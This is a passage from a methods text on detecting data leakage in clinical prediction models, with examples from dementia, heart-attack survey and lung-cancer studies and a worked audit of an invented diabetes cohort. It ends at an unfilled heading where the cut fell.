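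A family doctor looking for undiagnosed dementia should take notice of weight loss and withdrawal from friends, but a model's horizon will overstate how early these signs appear. If a ten-year model uses low activity as a predictor, the people it ranks higher for that reason will mostly be a few years from diagnosis, too late for a prevention programme that needs a decade to work. Such predictors are also not targets for prevention. If thinness is an effect of early dementia, persuading thin women to eat more would not lower their risk of it, however heavily a model relies on BMI.

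Published dementia models are often less accurate over longer periods. Farzana, Arian and Ahsan (2026), in *Evaluating Patient Representation Strategies for Early Prediction of Alzheimer's Disease*, tested models on US health records at several intervals before diagnosis. Accuracy generally fell as the interval lengthened. At 36 months, the AUROC was 0.738 for models that counted recorded events and 0.719 for models pretrained on other patients' records. In UK Biobank participants with cardiovascular disease, *Estimation of Machine Learning–Based Models to Predict Dementia Risk* reports AUROCs of 0.882 for dementia within five years and 0.824 within ten.

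*ITU-DESC* (2026), another UK Biobank model, ranked people about equally well over all three of its outcome windows. The share of participants with dementia rose from 0.15% in the shortest window to 2.27% in the longest, so cases in the shortest window made up only about 7% of those in the longest. The similar performance across windows is therefore fair evidence that the model does not depend on signs of imminent dementia.

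A model's accuracy years before diagnosis is weak evidence about its lifestyle variables, because the model can stay accurate even if those variables stop being predictive. According to *A critical review and classification of dementia risk assessment tools*, UK Biobank recruited people from their forties to their seventies, so age alone can produce a high AUROC there. Age is also among the main predictors in *Predicting Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis, a Decade or more Years before Onset*, whose model reached an AUROC of 0.80 using records from at least ten years before diagnosis. A more informative measure is how much the lifestyle variables improve a model that already includes age and sex, calculated separately for each number of years before diagnosis.

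A lifestyle variable may improve prediction less over longer follow-up because of leakage or for other reasons. *Interplay of genetic predisposition, plasma metabolome and Mediterranean diet in dementia risk* reports that a model including a Mediterranean diet score predicted dementia better over 15 years than over longer periods. The paper suggests that the substances measured in participants' blood vary within each person over time, which could explain the difference. Early disease that had already changed participants' diet or blood would give the same pattern.

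### Deciding whether to keep a behaviour

The analyst should first find out what period each answer describes, which may differ from the date of the questionnaire. Whitehall II's question about pastimes covered the last 12 months. "Have you ever smoked regularly?" covers a lifetime, and "What do you usually eat?" doesn't specify a period. In the diabetes model, an answer given at the check-up on 1 March 2024 is available in time. A diet history given in 2027 would be too late, even if it covered 2023, and a participant diagnosed in between may remember their earlier diet differently.

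If the cohort has several waves, the earliest answer is usually safest for a slow disease, which is why Topiwala and colleagues used the earliest alcohol record they had. Using the earliest answer makes predictions less accurate when the habit is a cause and its current level matters, as with smoking and heart attacks. With two or more answers, a column can also record change in the habit. That column belongs in a model meant to detect existing disease, but not in a model for healthy people.

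Some cohorts ask participants whether they recently changed their habits and why, and the answers are useful. Floud and colleagues excluded 113,666 women from the diet analysis, about 16% of those who answered, because they had changed their diet through illness in the previous five years. Low calorie intake still had a rate ratio of 1.75 for dementia in the first five years of follow-up. A woman with early dementia may not know that illness has changed how she eats, so the exclusion removes diet changes made in response to known disease but can miss early signs of dementia. In a prediction model, it is better to keep people who changed their habits because of illness and give them their own category, such as "quit smoking because of illness", since the model will also be used for patients like them.

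Only a gap between measuring a habit and counting cases deals with early signs of the disease. Studies of body weight and cancer commonly leave out the first five years of follow-up. Dementia needs a longer gap, and the analyst should try several lengths, as Ihira and colleagues did with three, six and nine years. As with mood, a habit that improves the model without a gap but adds nothing with a ten-year gap was mostly an early sign. The analyst should also check how many cases remain at each length. In the wrist-sensor study, leaving out the first seven years cut the cases from 286 to 122. The hazard ratio was 1.00, but the interval ran from 0.69 to 1.45, so a strong effect in either direction was still possible.

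Clinics record some behaviours only because of the diagnosis, and leaving a time gap between predictors and outcome does not fix this. A clinic may record sugar intake only for patients it has sent to a dietitian, or minutes of exercise only for those in cardiac rehabilitation. Such a column is a marker of the diagnosis even if the patient's habits never changed, so the analyst should drop it, along with any indicator of whether it is blank.

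## Testing a feature list for leakage

Tests on the data can expose mistakes in how an analyst has sorted variables into leaks and valid predictors, but they cannot do the sorting. Two files could contain identical numbers, including a column that reads "yes" for 400 of 1,000 cases and 90 of 9,000 non-cases. In one file, the column records a drug that doctors prescribed after the diagnosis. In the other, it records an inherited gene variant that helps cause the disease. The column's accuracy, importance score and p-value would be the same in both files, even though the drug is a leak and the gene variant is an excellent predictor.

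The tests are still worth running because they show the analyst where to look again.

### One variable at a time

The quickest check is to calculate the AUROC of each variable alone and review the variables from highest to lowest. The analyst should do the same for indicators of whether each value is missing, since the decision to order a test can leak the label. A variable with a nearly perfect AUROC is usually a copy of the label or part of the rule that defines it, like the total score in the autism data.

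A fixed cut-off misses many leaks. Korkmaz's R package bioLeak doubles each variable's distance from an AUROC of 0.5 and by default flags scores of 0.9 or more, which means an AUROC of at least 0.95. It would miss both the drug flag in the invented example (AUROC 0.695, score 0.39) and the breathing-support variable from the Romanian intensive care study (AUROC 0.94, score 0.88). In simulations without any real signal, bioLeak's scan flagged a nearly exact copy of the outcome in all 50 runs but never flagged a column holding each person's share of positive labels, which was the leaking column in Korkmaz's earlier demonstration.

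For yes/no columns, it also helps to look at the share of people with a "yes" who are cases. In the invented example, 82% of people taking the drug are cases, against 10% of the whole file. This does not show up in the AUROC because most cases do not take the drug.

Searching variable names is another quick way to find suspect predictors. In *A leakage-aware entropy screening protocol for structured biomarker panel evaluation*, Lakshmi Kumari and Maragathavalli (2026) searched the column names in ovarian cancer data from a screening trial and flagged exit status, eligibility codes and the number of days to a blood sample, among others. They also checked correlations with the outcome, importance scores and the written descriptions. Four of their five models had an AUROC of at least 0.9999 when they used every numeric column.

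A group of "clinical-lifestyle" variables still reached 0.973 after this audit. The researchers attribute this to well-established risk factors, which is hard to accept because such factors predict ovarian cancer only weakly. A leftover administrative column or a difference in how cases and controls entered the file seems more likely.

### The most important variables

After fitting the full model, the analyst ranks its variables by importance and asks how a clinician would know each one before the outcome. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues found the blood-pressure drugs in the Maine model this way. The analyst needs to know what lisinopril is for and to read far down the list, since the corneal-injury code in the Boston hospital data ranked 17th.

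The rankings are also approximate. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* measured the error on a model whose true importances are known because it adds up separate contributions from each variable and from some pairs of variables. Only about six of the top ten variables from LIME, which imitates a model with a simpler one around each prediction, were in the true top ten. KernelSHAP, which estimates each variable's contribution by sampling, did better. On a scale where 1 means the same order, its agreement with the true ranking was 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500.

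Importance scores also divide credit among variables that carry the same information, so three columns that all reflect a diabetes diagnosis may each look unremarkable. Removing all three at once and measuring the drop in the model's performance can reveal their combined effect.

### Tiers of predictors in a heart-attack survey

An ablation refits the model without some predictors to see how much its accuracy depends on them. The clearest example is the survey study, which used data from the 2022 Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS), a US telephone survey. Of the 442,067 respondents in the study, 25,108 (5.7%) said they had been told they had had a heart attack. The researchers sorted 39 predictors into tiers and fitted ten types of model to each tier, from logistic regression to large models pretrained on other tables.

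They fixed the tiers before fitting any models, because an analyst who chooses what to delete after seeing the results can stop at whichever feature list gives the accuracy they want.

The table gives the range over the ten models. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises precision, the share of flagged people who are cases, over all possible thresholds. For a model that guesses at random, the AUPRC equals the share of cases in the data, here 0.057.

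| Predictors | Number | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39 | 0.891–0.893 | 0.412–0.429 |
| Without angina or coronary heart disease, and without chest CT | 37 | 0.840–0.844 | 0.255–0.266 |
| Without prior stroke as well | 36 | 0.831–0.836 | 0.233–0.243 |
| Only self-reported items that involve no clinician | 15 | 0.818–0.823 | 0.210–0.219 |

Removing the angina and chest CT columns lowered every model's AUROC by 0.049 to 0.051. Removing prior stroke lowered it by about another 0.008. With 37 predictors, the best and worst models differed by only 0.0045, so keeping the angina and chest CT columns could have raised AUROC far more than changing the algorithm.

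### Why the precision-recall area fell further

The AUPRC fell from about 0.42 to 0.26. Measured from the level of guessing, the models lost over 40% of their AUPRC but only about 13% of their AUROC. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove a pair of formulas that explains the difference. Take the score t of each case in turn. Let FPR(t) be the share of non-cases who score above t, F(t) the share of all people who score above t, and p the share of cases in the data. Then

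AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of FPR(t)/F(t)

where both averages run over the cases. Dividing by F(t) gives extra weight to mistakes at the top of the ranking, where few people score higher. Suppose ten non-cases displace ten cases from the top 100 places. Precision there drops by ten percentage points. The same exchange among the top 2,000 lowers precision by half a point. The AUROC gives a non-case the same weight wherever it outranks a case.

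The angina column probably affected the top of the model's ranking most. About 6% of respondents reported angina or coronary heart disease, nearly the same share as reported a heart attack, and a model with that column would rank many of them highest. In the invented example, patients with the drug flag likewise filled almost all of the first 500 places.

A clinic with a fixed number of places should care about this part of the ranking, so the fall in AUPRC is the more useful figure for it. McDermott and colleagues show that, contrary to common belief, AUPRC is not always the better measure when an outcome is rare, and that choosing models by AUPRC can favour groups in which the outcome is more frequent. AUPRC also depends on p, so an analyst should not compare its values between files with different shares of cases.

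### Angina, chest scans and strokes without dates

It is unclear whether all of the 0.05 is leakage, because the survey answers don't show when a condition was diagnosed. The *LLCP 2022 Codebook Report* lists the questions on heart attack, on angina or coronary heart disease, and on stroke as "ever told" items.

Coronary heart disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart, causes most heart attacks. A doctor who treats a heart attack will usually find the disease and tell the patient, which makes the patient's survey answer a post-diagnostic marker. But some respondents had angina for ten years before their heart attack. In a cohort with dates, angina recorded at the start would be one of the best legitimate predictors of a first heart attack. The survey answers are undated, so nobody can separate the two groups. Dropping the column is the cautious choice, but the survey data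 don't establish the study's conclusion that the extra accuracy "is leakage, not learning".

The chest scan is more ambiguous. In North Carolina's part of the 2022 survey, 80.1% of people with a history of heart attack, coronary heart disease or stroke had received a chest CT, compared with 34.0% of people without one, according to NCDHHS, the state's health department. Used alone, the scan column would identify such a history with an AUROC of about 0.73. But scans were also common among people with chronic lung disease (72.5%), people with diabetes (66.9%) and current smokers (54.4%). The column therefore partly reflects smoking and poor health, which often come before a heart attack.

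An analyst could split the column by the purpose of the scan. NCDHHS's *2022 BRFSS Survey Results* shows that only 22.7% of those asked in North Carolina said that a scan was mainly to check for lung cancer, and CDC's *Summary Matrix of Calculated Variables (CV) in the 2022 Data File* lists separate variables for the purpose and timing of these scans. There is a fair case for keeping scans done for lung-cancer screening, because they follow from age and smoking, but a scan for chest pain may be a result of the heart attack itself. If the column is not split, it should be excluded.

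The case for keeping prior stroke is the strongest. Strokes and heart attacks share causes such as smoking and high blood pressure, and a stroke is neither a test nor a treatment for a heart attack. But a heart attack sometimes causes a stroke, because clots can form in the damaged heart. The researchers kept stroke in their main tier and removed it only in a side analysis, and they accept that the line could reasonably be drawn elsewhere.

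Even the list of 15 predictors includes self-rated health, days of poor physical health, exercise and smoking, all of which can change after a heart attack. Whichever tier of predictors a model uses, everyone labeled as a case already knows about their heart attack, so none of these AUROCs measures how well a model finds undetected disease or predicts a future event.

### What a fall in accuracy can mean

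A large fall in performance can mean that the analyst removed a good predictor rather than a leak, and the ablation cannot distinguish the two, as the angina column shows. In the ovarian cancer study, the AUROC fell from nearly 1.0 with all numeric columns to about 0.70 with blood markers alone. Some of that fall must come from leaving out legitimate predictors such as age, because the smaller list excluded the clinical variables as well as the administrative ones.

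Removing a leaking column may barely lower the AUROC if other columns contain the same information. Suppose the invented file also records visits to a specialist nurse, and the 490 people who take the drug are exactly those who see the nurse. Deleting either column leaves the AUROC at 0.81, but deleting both lowers it to 0.70. In the study of Chinese students, the anxiety scale similarly looked dispensable because other questionnaires contained much of the same information.

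Analysts can reduce this problem by deleting variables in groups that share a source, such as all those that exist only because a clinic recorded them. They can also start with age and sex and add one group at a time. A suspect group that improves performance a great deal on its own is worth re-examining, even if removing it from the full model barely lowers performance.

The size of each fall also depends on the order of removal. Removing stroke after angina and the chest scan produced a fall of 0.008, but the fall might have been smaller if stroke had been removed before them. Korkmaz gives the same warning about an ovarian cancer example in which the AUROC rose from 0.610 to 0.810 in three steps. Leaking columns accounted for 47% of the rise, but a different order would have given a different percentage.

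### Accuracy by time to outcome

If the data include dates, the analyst can group the cases by time from prediction to diagnosis and, without refitting the model, calculate its AUROC for each group against the same non-cases. The overall AUROC is the average of the groups' AUROCs, weighted by their numbers of cases. If the AUROC is 0.95 for the fifth of cases diagnosed within three months and 0.70 for the rest, the overall AUROC is an unremarkable 0.75.

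A sharp peak in the first weeks suggests that doctors were already investigating or that some cases were prevalent. New codes in the Maine test year showed this pattern, clustering in the first three months. An early sign usually fades over months or years, and a lasting cause fades least. These patterns can overlap, because a fast-growing tumour can produce its first symptom only weeks before it is found. *Explainable Machine Learning for Head and Neck Cancer Risk Stratification* likewise notes that symptom codes may surge shortly before diagnosis, and recommends measuring performance over time.

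Each group needs enough cases to give stable figures, and the group with the shortest interval often has the fewest. The heart-attack survey has no dates, so it cannot be used for this check.

### Rebuilding the features without later records

The most exact check compares feature tables rather than model accuracy. The analyst builds the feature table with the usual code, deletes each person's raw records dated after their prediction time, and builds the table again. If any value differs between the two tables, a later record has influenced it.

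Sarkar and Thakur (2026), in *OncoTraj*, found a leak in their benchmark of 813 patients with a type of lung cancer who took the drug osimertinib. One task was to predict from data available at the start of treatment whether the cancer would progress. Early models reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94, which the researchers found suspicious. Two features, the latest share of tumour DNA carrying a mutation and its rate of change, included samples taken after treatment began, some of them close to the progression itself. When the researchers cut off the records at the start of treatment, the AUROC fell to chance. They then added an automated test that compares the features built with and without this cutoff, to catch the error if it returns.

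An automated test of this kind also finds leaks too weak to raise suspicion. In a cohort study, the analyst deletes later waves of data collection instead of later records. The blood-pressure class in the Australian study would have failed this test, because it summarised years in which the researchers were counting outcomes.

The test depends on accurate dates. A hospital may date a diagnosis code to admission although staff entered it after discharge, and the code would then survive the deletion. A field that staff overwrite later would also survive. *OncoTraj* lists among its features the number of days from the start of treatment to its end or to the last follow-up. At the start of treatment that number is zero for everyone, but an end date stored in a row dated by the first dose would pass a test that only deletes rows. This leak probably did not occur, because the final models performed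 too poorly to have used such an informative column.

The test also misses leaks that involve no later record. Nearly every patient on the drug eventually progresses, so the researchers changed their label to progression within 12 months. Of the 813 patients, 107 came from a trial supplement without individual dates, and the researchers had given them all the same assumed date, about 19 months after the start. All 107 were therefore negative at 12 months, and a model could classify them correctly from the column that named the data source. The AUROC was 0.716 with that column and 0.680 without it. Testing each data source separately exposed the problem. Within the largest source, the AUROC was 0.596, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.478 to 0.714, so the model may have had no skill.

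### What bioLeak checks

bioLeak combines several automatic checks in one audit. It shuffles the labels to see whether the model's accuracy exceeds chance, tests whether the split into folds is associated with laboratory batch or study, scans each variable alone, scans all variables jointly, and looks for near-duplicate samples.

The joint scan can detect leakage that the single-variable scan misses. In the ovarian cancer example, Korkmaz added a noisy copy of the outcome to the predictors. Its single-variable score was 0.54 (an AUROC of 0.77), below the cut-off. The joint scan gave p = 0.0099 with the added columns and p = 0.27 without them.

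However, the joint scan also responds to real predictors. In simulations without any real signal, it gave a warning in 74% of runs with a leak and 6% of clean runs. With a real signal, it gave a warning in every run, with or without a leak. The quick form of the label shuffle, which does not refit the model, has the same weakness and produced a significant result in 84% of clean runs with a real signal. Most health data contain some real signal, so an analyst will seldom learn much from a warning alone.

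The bioLeak package can also measure how much more accurate a leaky version of an analysis is than a guarded one, but the analyst has to decide which columns to leave out of the guarded version. Korkmaz writes that bioLeak "does not prove the absence of leakage".

### Validation in other data

The survey researchers applied their 2022 models unchanged to 430,755 respondents from 2023, and the AUROC fell by less than 0.002. This is good evidence that the models were stable, but the researchers tested only the version with 34 predictors, which lacks the angina and chest CT columns. A model with the angina column would probably have been just as stable, since people who have had a heart attack presumably report angina about as often from one year to the next.

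A second dataset has the same leak if it defines or records the outcome in the same way. *Machine learning for risk stratification of hypertensive disorders of pregnancy*, a Tanzanian study, acknowledges that blood pressure was both a predictor and part of the outcome, and lists validation on an independent dataset among the steps taken to reduce the effect. If the same thresholds define the outcome in that dataset, validation will only show that the model can rediscover them.

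Researchers who validate a model can also repeat its error. *Machine learning for the prediction of spontaneous preterm birth* re-examined a published model whose developers seemed to have selected its genes using the test data. Its own first attempt had made the same mistake, which a reviewer noticed. Validation is a stronger test for a leak through the label when the new data take the outcome from an independent source, and for a leak through treatment when they cover people who have not yet been diagnosed.

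### Can statistics identify leakage?

Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues argue that no statistical method can detect data leakage, and that analysts need to understand conceptually how the predictors affect the outcome over time. The two identical files at the start of this section support this view. Algorithms that infer causal directions from data can sometimes do better when a file has many variables, but only under assumptions about how the data arose. Even a correct causal direction does not show whether a value was available at the prediction time.

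The deletion test proved that later records had entered the lung-cancer features. It isn't a counterexample, because it uses dates, which are knowledge of how the data arose, and no statistics.

Statistics can help to find leaks, so the critics' claim is too strong if it means otherwise. The critics found the blood-pressure drugs in a ranking that an algorithm had produced, and Sarkar and Thakur began their search because an AUROC of 0.92 was implausible. In both cases, researchers suspected a leak because of a statistical result and used their knowledge of the data to confirm it. Weak leaks, such as a drug that only a tenth of the cases take, do not produce results that raise suspicion.

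## A worked audit of a cohort feature list

An audit starts with the origin of the file, because the analyst can't judge a column without knowing how the data arose. If nobody can say who collected the data, where, when and why, the analyst should stop, because every later step relies on dates and definitions that will be unavailable.

### Data of unknown origin

Many published models would fail at this point. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, that anyone can download from the data-sharing website Kaggle. The datasets' documentation was checked against nine items of TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for reporting prediction models, and scored 0 out of 9, according to QUT (2026), the lead author's university. The datasets had been used to build models in 125 published studies. Three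 of the models showed evidence of use in clinical practice, and 86 review articles had cited the models.

Simple checks would have raised doubts. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that the files held thousands of duplicated patients and hardly any missing values. Real clinical records are full of gaps. Papers that used the same stroke data also disagreed about its source, giving several different origins, including clinics in Bangladesh, the World Health Organization and the consulting firm McKinsey.

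Wide use of a dataset does not establish where its data came from. When Gibson and a colleague raised their concerns, one paper's corresponding author replied with a list of 25 other articles that had used the same data. The journal later retracted the paper. In July 2026, another group justified using the stroke dataset because more than 100 articles had already done so, and took that figure from the work that had exposed the problem (Retraction Watch, *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*, 2026).

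Kaggle says synthetic data are legitimate for benchmarking and development but should not serve as primary evidence for medical decisions. That is a fair defence of a file used only to compare algorithms, but it does not cover most of these studies, because 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. Nobody yet knows how common such files are, and the same team plans to audit 100 more Kaggle datasets to find out.

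The rule also applies to single columns. If the study team can explain every variable except "sugar status", the analyst drops that variable and continues.

### The invented cohort

The rest of this audit uses an invented cohort with invented figures. In 2015, a regional study team examined 10,000 adults aged 40 to 74. Most had also attended in 2010, and the team invited everyone back in 2020. At each visit, nurses measured the participants and took blood, and the participants filled in a questionnaire. The team can also read the participants' family doctor records, including prescriptions.

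A clinic wants to use the model to decide whom to invite to a diabetes prevention course. The prediction time is the day the blood results from the 2015 visit arrive, up to a week after the visit. A person counts as a case if a family doctor records type 2 diabetes in the next five years, or if fasting glucose and HbA1c both reach their diagnostic thresholds at the 2020 visit. About 1,000 people missed that visit, so their labels depend only on the doctors' records.

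The analyst removes prevalent cases first, because several later decisions are safe only after this step. Of the 10,000 people, 780 had a diagnosis of diabetes or a record of diabetic eye screening, 130 more had both blood tests at or above the threshold in 2015, and another 40 took insulin or metformin, as discussed below. That leaves 9,050 people, of whom 585 developed diabetes.

| Variable | Relation to the outcome | Decision | Reason |
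|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Background marker | Keep | Every clinic knows it |
| Parent or sibling with diabetes | Background marker | Keep if the answer dates from 2010 or 2015 | People often learn their family history after their own diagnosis |
| Waist size, 2015 | Cause | Keep | Measured at the visit |
| Polycystic ovary syndrome, or diabetes in a past pregnancy | Cause or background marker | Keep | Doctors entered these diagnoses before the visit |
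| Fasting glucose, 2015 | Earlier value of a label-defining variable | Keep if it plays no part in the label | Only the 2020 value helps to decide the label |
| Highest glucose on file | Label-defining | Drop | The study team updated it in 2020 |
| Insulin, 2015 | Post-diagnostic marker | Use to exclude | Users almost certainly have diabetes already |
| Metformin, 2015 | Usually a post-diagnostic marker | Use to exclude, except for polycystic ovary syndrome | See below |
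| Steroid tablets, 2015 | Cause | Keep | They raise blood sugar, and doctors prescribe them for other diseases |
| Statin, 2015 | Marker of heart risk | Keep if the prescription predates the visit | People who take one because of known diabetes are already out |
| Thirst | Early sign | Drop | Diabetic thirst mostly starts above the threshold, and the blood tests have removed those people |
| Fatigue | Early sign, or unrelated | Keep if the 2010 answer predicts about as well as the 2015 answer | A recent answer that predicts much better suggests disease already under way |
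| Mood score, 2015 | Possible cause; a reaction in people who know they have diabetes | Keep | The people with a known diagnosis are out |
| Self-rated health, 2015 | Summary of many illnesses | Keep | Same reason; the 2020 answer would be a leak |
| Low-sugar diet, 2015 | Habit, or response to a warning | Keep if the questionnaire asked for the reason | "On medical advice" needs its own category |
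| Weight loss since 2010 | Protective, or an early sign | Keep if the person lost weight on purpose | See below |
| Stopped smoking since 2010 | Habit, or response to illness | Keep if the reason is on file | Quitting through illness needs its own category |
| Number of glucose tests, 2013 to 2015 | Marker of a doctor's suspicion | Drop | See below |
| Diabetic eye screening before the visit | Post-diagnostic marker | Use to exclude | Clinics invite only people with diabetes |
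| Date of last contact with the study | Result of later events | Drop | Nobody knows it in 2015 |
| Diabetes code, 2015 to 2020 | The label itself | Drop | It belongs in the outcome column |

Much of the table would change if the clinic wanted to find undiagnosed diabetes without taking blood from everyone. The 130 people whose diabetes the blood tests revealed would become the cases. Fasting glucose would become label-defining and have to be excluded. Thirst, fatigue and unexplained weight loss would be among the best predictors available.

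### Metformin

After the analyst removes everyone with a diagnosis or with both blood tests at the threshold, 60 people on metformin remain. The records list polycystic ovary syndrome as the reason for 25 of them and prediabetes (raised blood sugar below the diabetic range) for 20. The records list no reason for the other 15.

The 15 patients probably have diabetes that their doctors never coded. Metformin lowers blood sugar, so it could be keeping their test results below the threshold. If the analyst leaves them in and the doctors enter the missing codes by 2020, the study will count 15 existing cases as new, for a total of 600 instead of 585.

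The AUROC would barely change. Suppose the model reaches 0.75 without them. The 15 are only 2.5% of the cases, so even if the model ranked all of them above every non-case, the AUROC would rise by about 0.006 (2.5% of the remaining 0.25). But they would take 15 of the first 100 places on the prevention course.

The 20 people with prediabetes are harder to decide about. They have no recorded diabetes, and their prescriptions pass the check on dates. But their doctors have already identified them as high risk and started preventive treatment, which is the decision the model is supposed to support. Metformin also affects the label, since it can delay diabetes and hide it from the 2020 blood tests. In the Diabetes Prevention Program, a US trial published in 2002, it cut the rate of new diabetes by 31%. It seems better to exclude these people, although a clinic that wanted to offer the course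 to people already on metformin would then have no model for them.

The 25 women with polycystic ovary syndrome stay in the cohort. The syndrome raises the risk of diabetes, so the analyst uses that diagnosis as the predictor and deletes the metformin column, which would now be only a less accurate indicator of the syndrome. Some of these women may also have diabetes that metformin conceals, which the records cannot rule out. Adding the 5 insulin users who had no diabetes diagnosis brings the total exclusions to 40.

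### The number of glucose tests

The number of glucose tests each person's doctor ordered in the two years before the visit is known when the prediction is made, and predicts the outcome well. Among the 400 people with three or more tests, 17.5% developed diabetes, compared with 6.0% of the others. An automatic selection method would probably keep this feature.

However, doctors order more tests for people with borderline results. The cohort measured everyone's glucose in 2015, so the analyst compares people whose 2015 glucose was similar.

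| Fasting glucose, 2015 | Tests in the previous two years | People | New cases | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 to 125 mg/dL | Three or more | 300 | 66 | 22% |
| 110 to 125 mg/dL | Fewer than three | 1,200 | 240 | 20% |
| Under 110 mg/dL | Three or more | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| Under 110 mg/dL | Fewer than three | 7,450 | 275 | 3.7% |

The test count adds almost nothing once the model has the glucose value, and there are two good reasons to drop it. A clinic where doctors test less would record lower counts for people at the same risk. Testing frequency can also affect the label. About 1,000 people missed the 2020 visit, so only a doctor's test could reveal diabetes in them, and those whose doctors test often are more likely to be diagnosed, whatever their true risk.

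If the cohort had never measured glucose in 2015, the case for keeping the count would be stronger, because it would be the only trace of earlier borderline results. It would then carry information about risk, mixed with information about doctors. The analyst could keep it for use in the same practices, provided they state this limit when reporting the model.

### Weight loss since 2010

A clinician and an analyst are more likely to disagree about weight loss than about any other variable in this list. Weight loss can lower the risk of type 2 diabetes or be an early sign of the disease. In the invented cohort, 600 people lost at least 5% of their weight between the 2010 and 2015 visits. Their risk of diabetes was 5.8%, compared with 6.5% for everyone else, and an analyst who compared only these two figures would conclude that weight loss hardly matters.

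The 2015 questionnaire included a question about whether the person had meant to lose weight. Diabetes developed in 17 (4%) of the 420 who had meant to and 18 (10%) of the 180 who had not, and 11 of those 18 were diagnosed within a year. The column had combined two opposite associations that nearly cancelled out.

Unplanned weight loss could still predict diabetes after the 2015 blood tests had excluded anyone clearly over the diabetic threshold, because some people were probably just under it with the disease already progressing. Others may have had a different illness, such as pancreatic cancer, which can cause both weight loss and diabetes that a doctor may at first record as type 2. Either way, these people need a doctor to investigate, and a prevention course would do little for them.

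The analyst therefore keeps a column for deliberate weight loss and leaves out unplanned loss. The split is imperfect because there are only eighteen cases, and someone who lost their appetite through illness may attribute the weight loss to a diet. The clinic must also be able to reproduce the column. If it has no weight from five years earlier, the model needs a question that patients can answer on the day. Without a question about intention, the analyst should drop the column.

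### Ten questions and who answers them

The audit has ten questions, and no one person can answer them all. In their guide to hospital records, Albu and colleagues separate the engineer who extracts the data from the researcher who prepares them for a model. For example, hospital records can contain test patients, invented people whom software staff use to try out a new version. An engineer can remove them with a list of known identifiers, but a researcher who receives the finished file may never recognise them. In a cohort, the data manager has the engineer's role.

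| | Question | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who collected the data, where, when and why? | Data manager |
| 2 | Who will use the prediction, at what moment and for what decision? | Clinician |
| 3 | What exact rule produces the label, and which columns feed it? | Data manager supplies the code; analyst lists the columns |
| 4 | Who already has the condition at the prediction time, and can the clinic recognise them in the same way? | Clinician and analyst |
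| 5 | When did each value become available, and could a later visit have changed it? | Data manager |
| 6 | Does the value, or the fact that it is missing, depend on someone's suspicion or treatment of the condition? | Clinician |
| 7 | Could the undiagnosed disease have changed the value, and does that matter for this use? | Clinician |
| 8 | Does another column carry the same information as one already dropped? | Analyst, with the clinician |
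| 9 | Do the features stay the same after all later visits are deleted? | Analyst |
| 10 | Which groups of columns supply most of the accuracy, and can the clinician explain why? | Analyst and clinician |

The audit ends if the first question has no answer. If any other question has no answer for a column, the auditor usually drops that column.

The clinician and the analyst should sort the columns separately before anyone fits a model, then compare their results. Systematic reviewers already work this way. In *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review of models for women who have had diabetes in pregnancy, two reviewers rated every study independently and settled their differences by discussion. Sorting 21 variables this way takes an afternoon, but sorting 2,000 is impractical. For a list that long, the pair can sort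 groups of columns that share a source, such as all pharmacy columns, and check individually only those that seem out of place.

Most disagreements are about facts or purpose. If the analyst thinks the family-history answer dates from 2020 and the clinician thinks it dates from 2015, the data manager can look it up. If the clinician wants to keep fatigue because it helps to find ill patients, the clinician and analyst have different uses for the model in mind and should return to question 2. If they still differ in judgement, the cautious course is to leave the variable out of the main model, fit a second model that includes it and publish both results. They should agree on this before seeing any accuracy figures.

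### What reviewers will look for

Several of the 27 TRIPOD+AI items overlap with the audit. According to the *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024), researchers should report the data source and collection dates, explain how they chose the initial predictors, and state how and when they measured each one, which should be no later than the moment of use. They should also report treatments that people received before the start of follow-up, which in the invented cohort would include metformin and steroids.

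Under the item closest to label leakage, researchers may need to confirm only in some instances that no predictor helped to define the outcome or serves as a proxy for it. If the confirmation is missing, a reader cannot tell whether the researchers checked. An audit table in the supplement shows that they did, and they can also use it to respond to a reviewer who objects to baseline glucose on the list.

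TRIPOD+AI covers what researchers report, and its companion tool, PROBAST+AI, is for judging whether the work is sound. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. An assessor answers each with yes, probably yes, probably no, no or no information, and a single "no" does not automatically condemn the study. The scale would also suit the clinician and analyst when they sort the features separately, because they could answer "no information" for an undated column instead of guessing.

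The invented cohort does well on the four questions about predictors. These are whether the researchers defined and assessed the predictors in the same way for everyone, whether they preprocessed them in the same way, whether they assessed them without knowing the outcome, and whether the predictors would be available when someone uses the model. Nobody knew the 2020 outcome when the researchers measured the predictors in 2015, and the table above covers availability.

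The cohort does less well on whether researchers assessed the outcome without using or knowing the predictors. The 2020 blood tests meet this condition, but the family doctors' diagnoses do not, because a doctor who knows that a patient is heavy and has a diabetic mother is quicker to order a test. "Probably no" would be a fair answer for the diagnoses. The analyst could check their effect by refitting the model on only the people who came in 2020.

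Someone searching *PROBAST+AI* for "leakage" could miss these questions, because its glossary defines data leakage as data from model development getting into the evaluation. A model that uses insulin to predict diabetes could pass the question about leakage between training and test data but fail the one about availability.

Recent reviews suggest that many clinical prediction models are at risk of bias. *Applications of Machine Learning for Early Diagnosis and Prognosis*, a review of kidney-disease models, rated 49 of 57 publications at high risk of bias, and several of them used predictors that had also determined the outcome. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification* applied the tool to eight main studies of type 2 diabetes and had serious concerns about six. Four of the eight were presented as predicting risk but used cross-sectional data on existing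 diabetes. The model with the highest AUROCs in that review, 0.96 internally and 0.90 externally, distinguished people who said they had diabetes from people who said they did not.

### The variable availability statement

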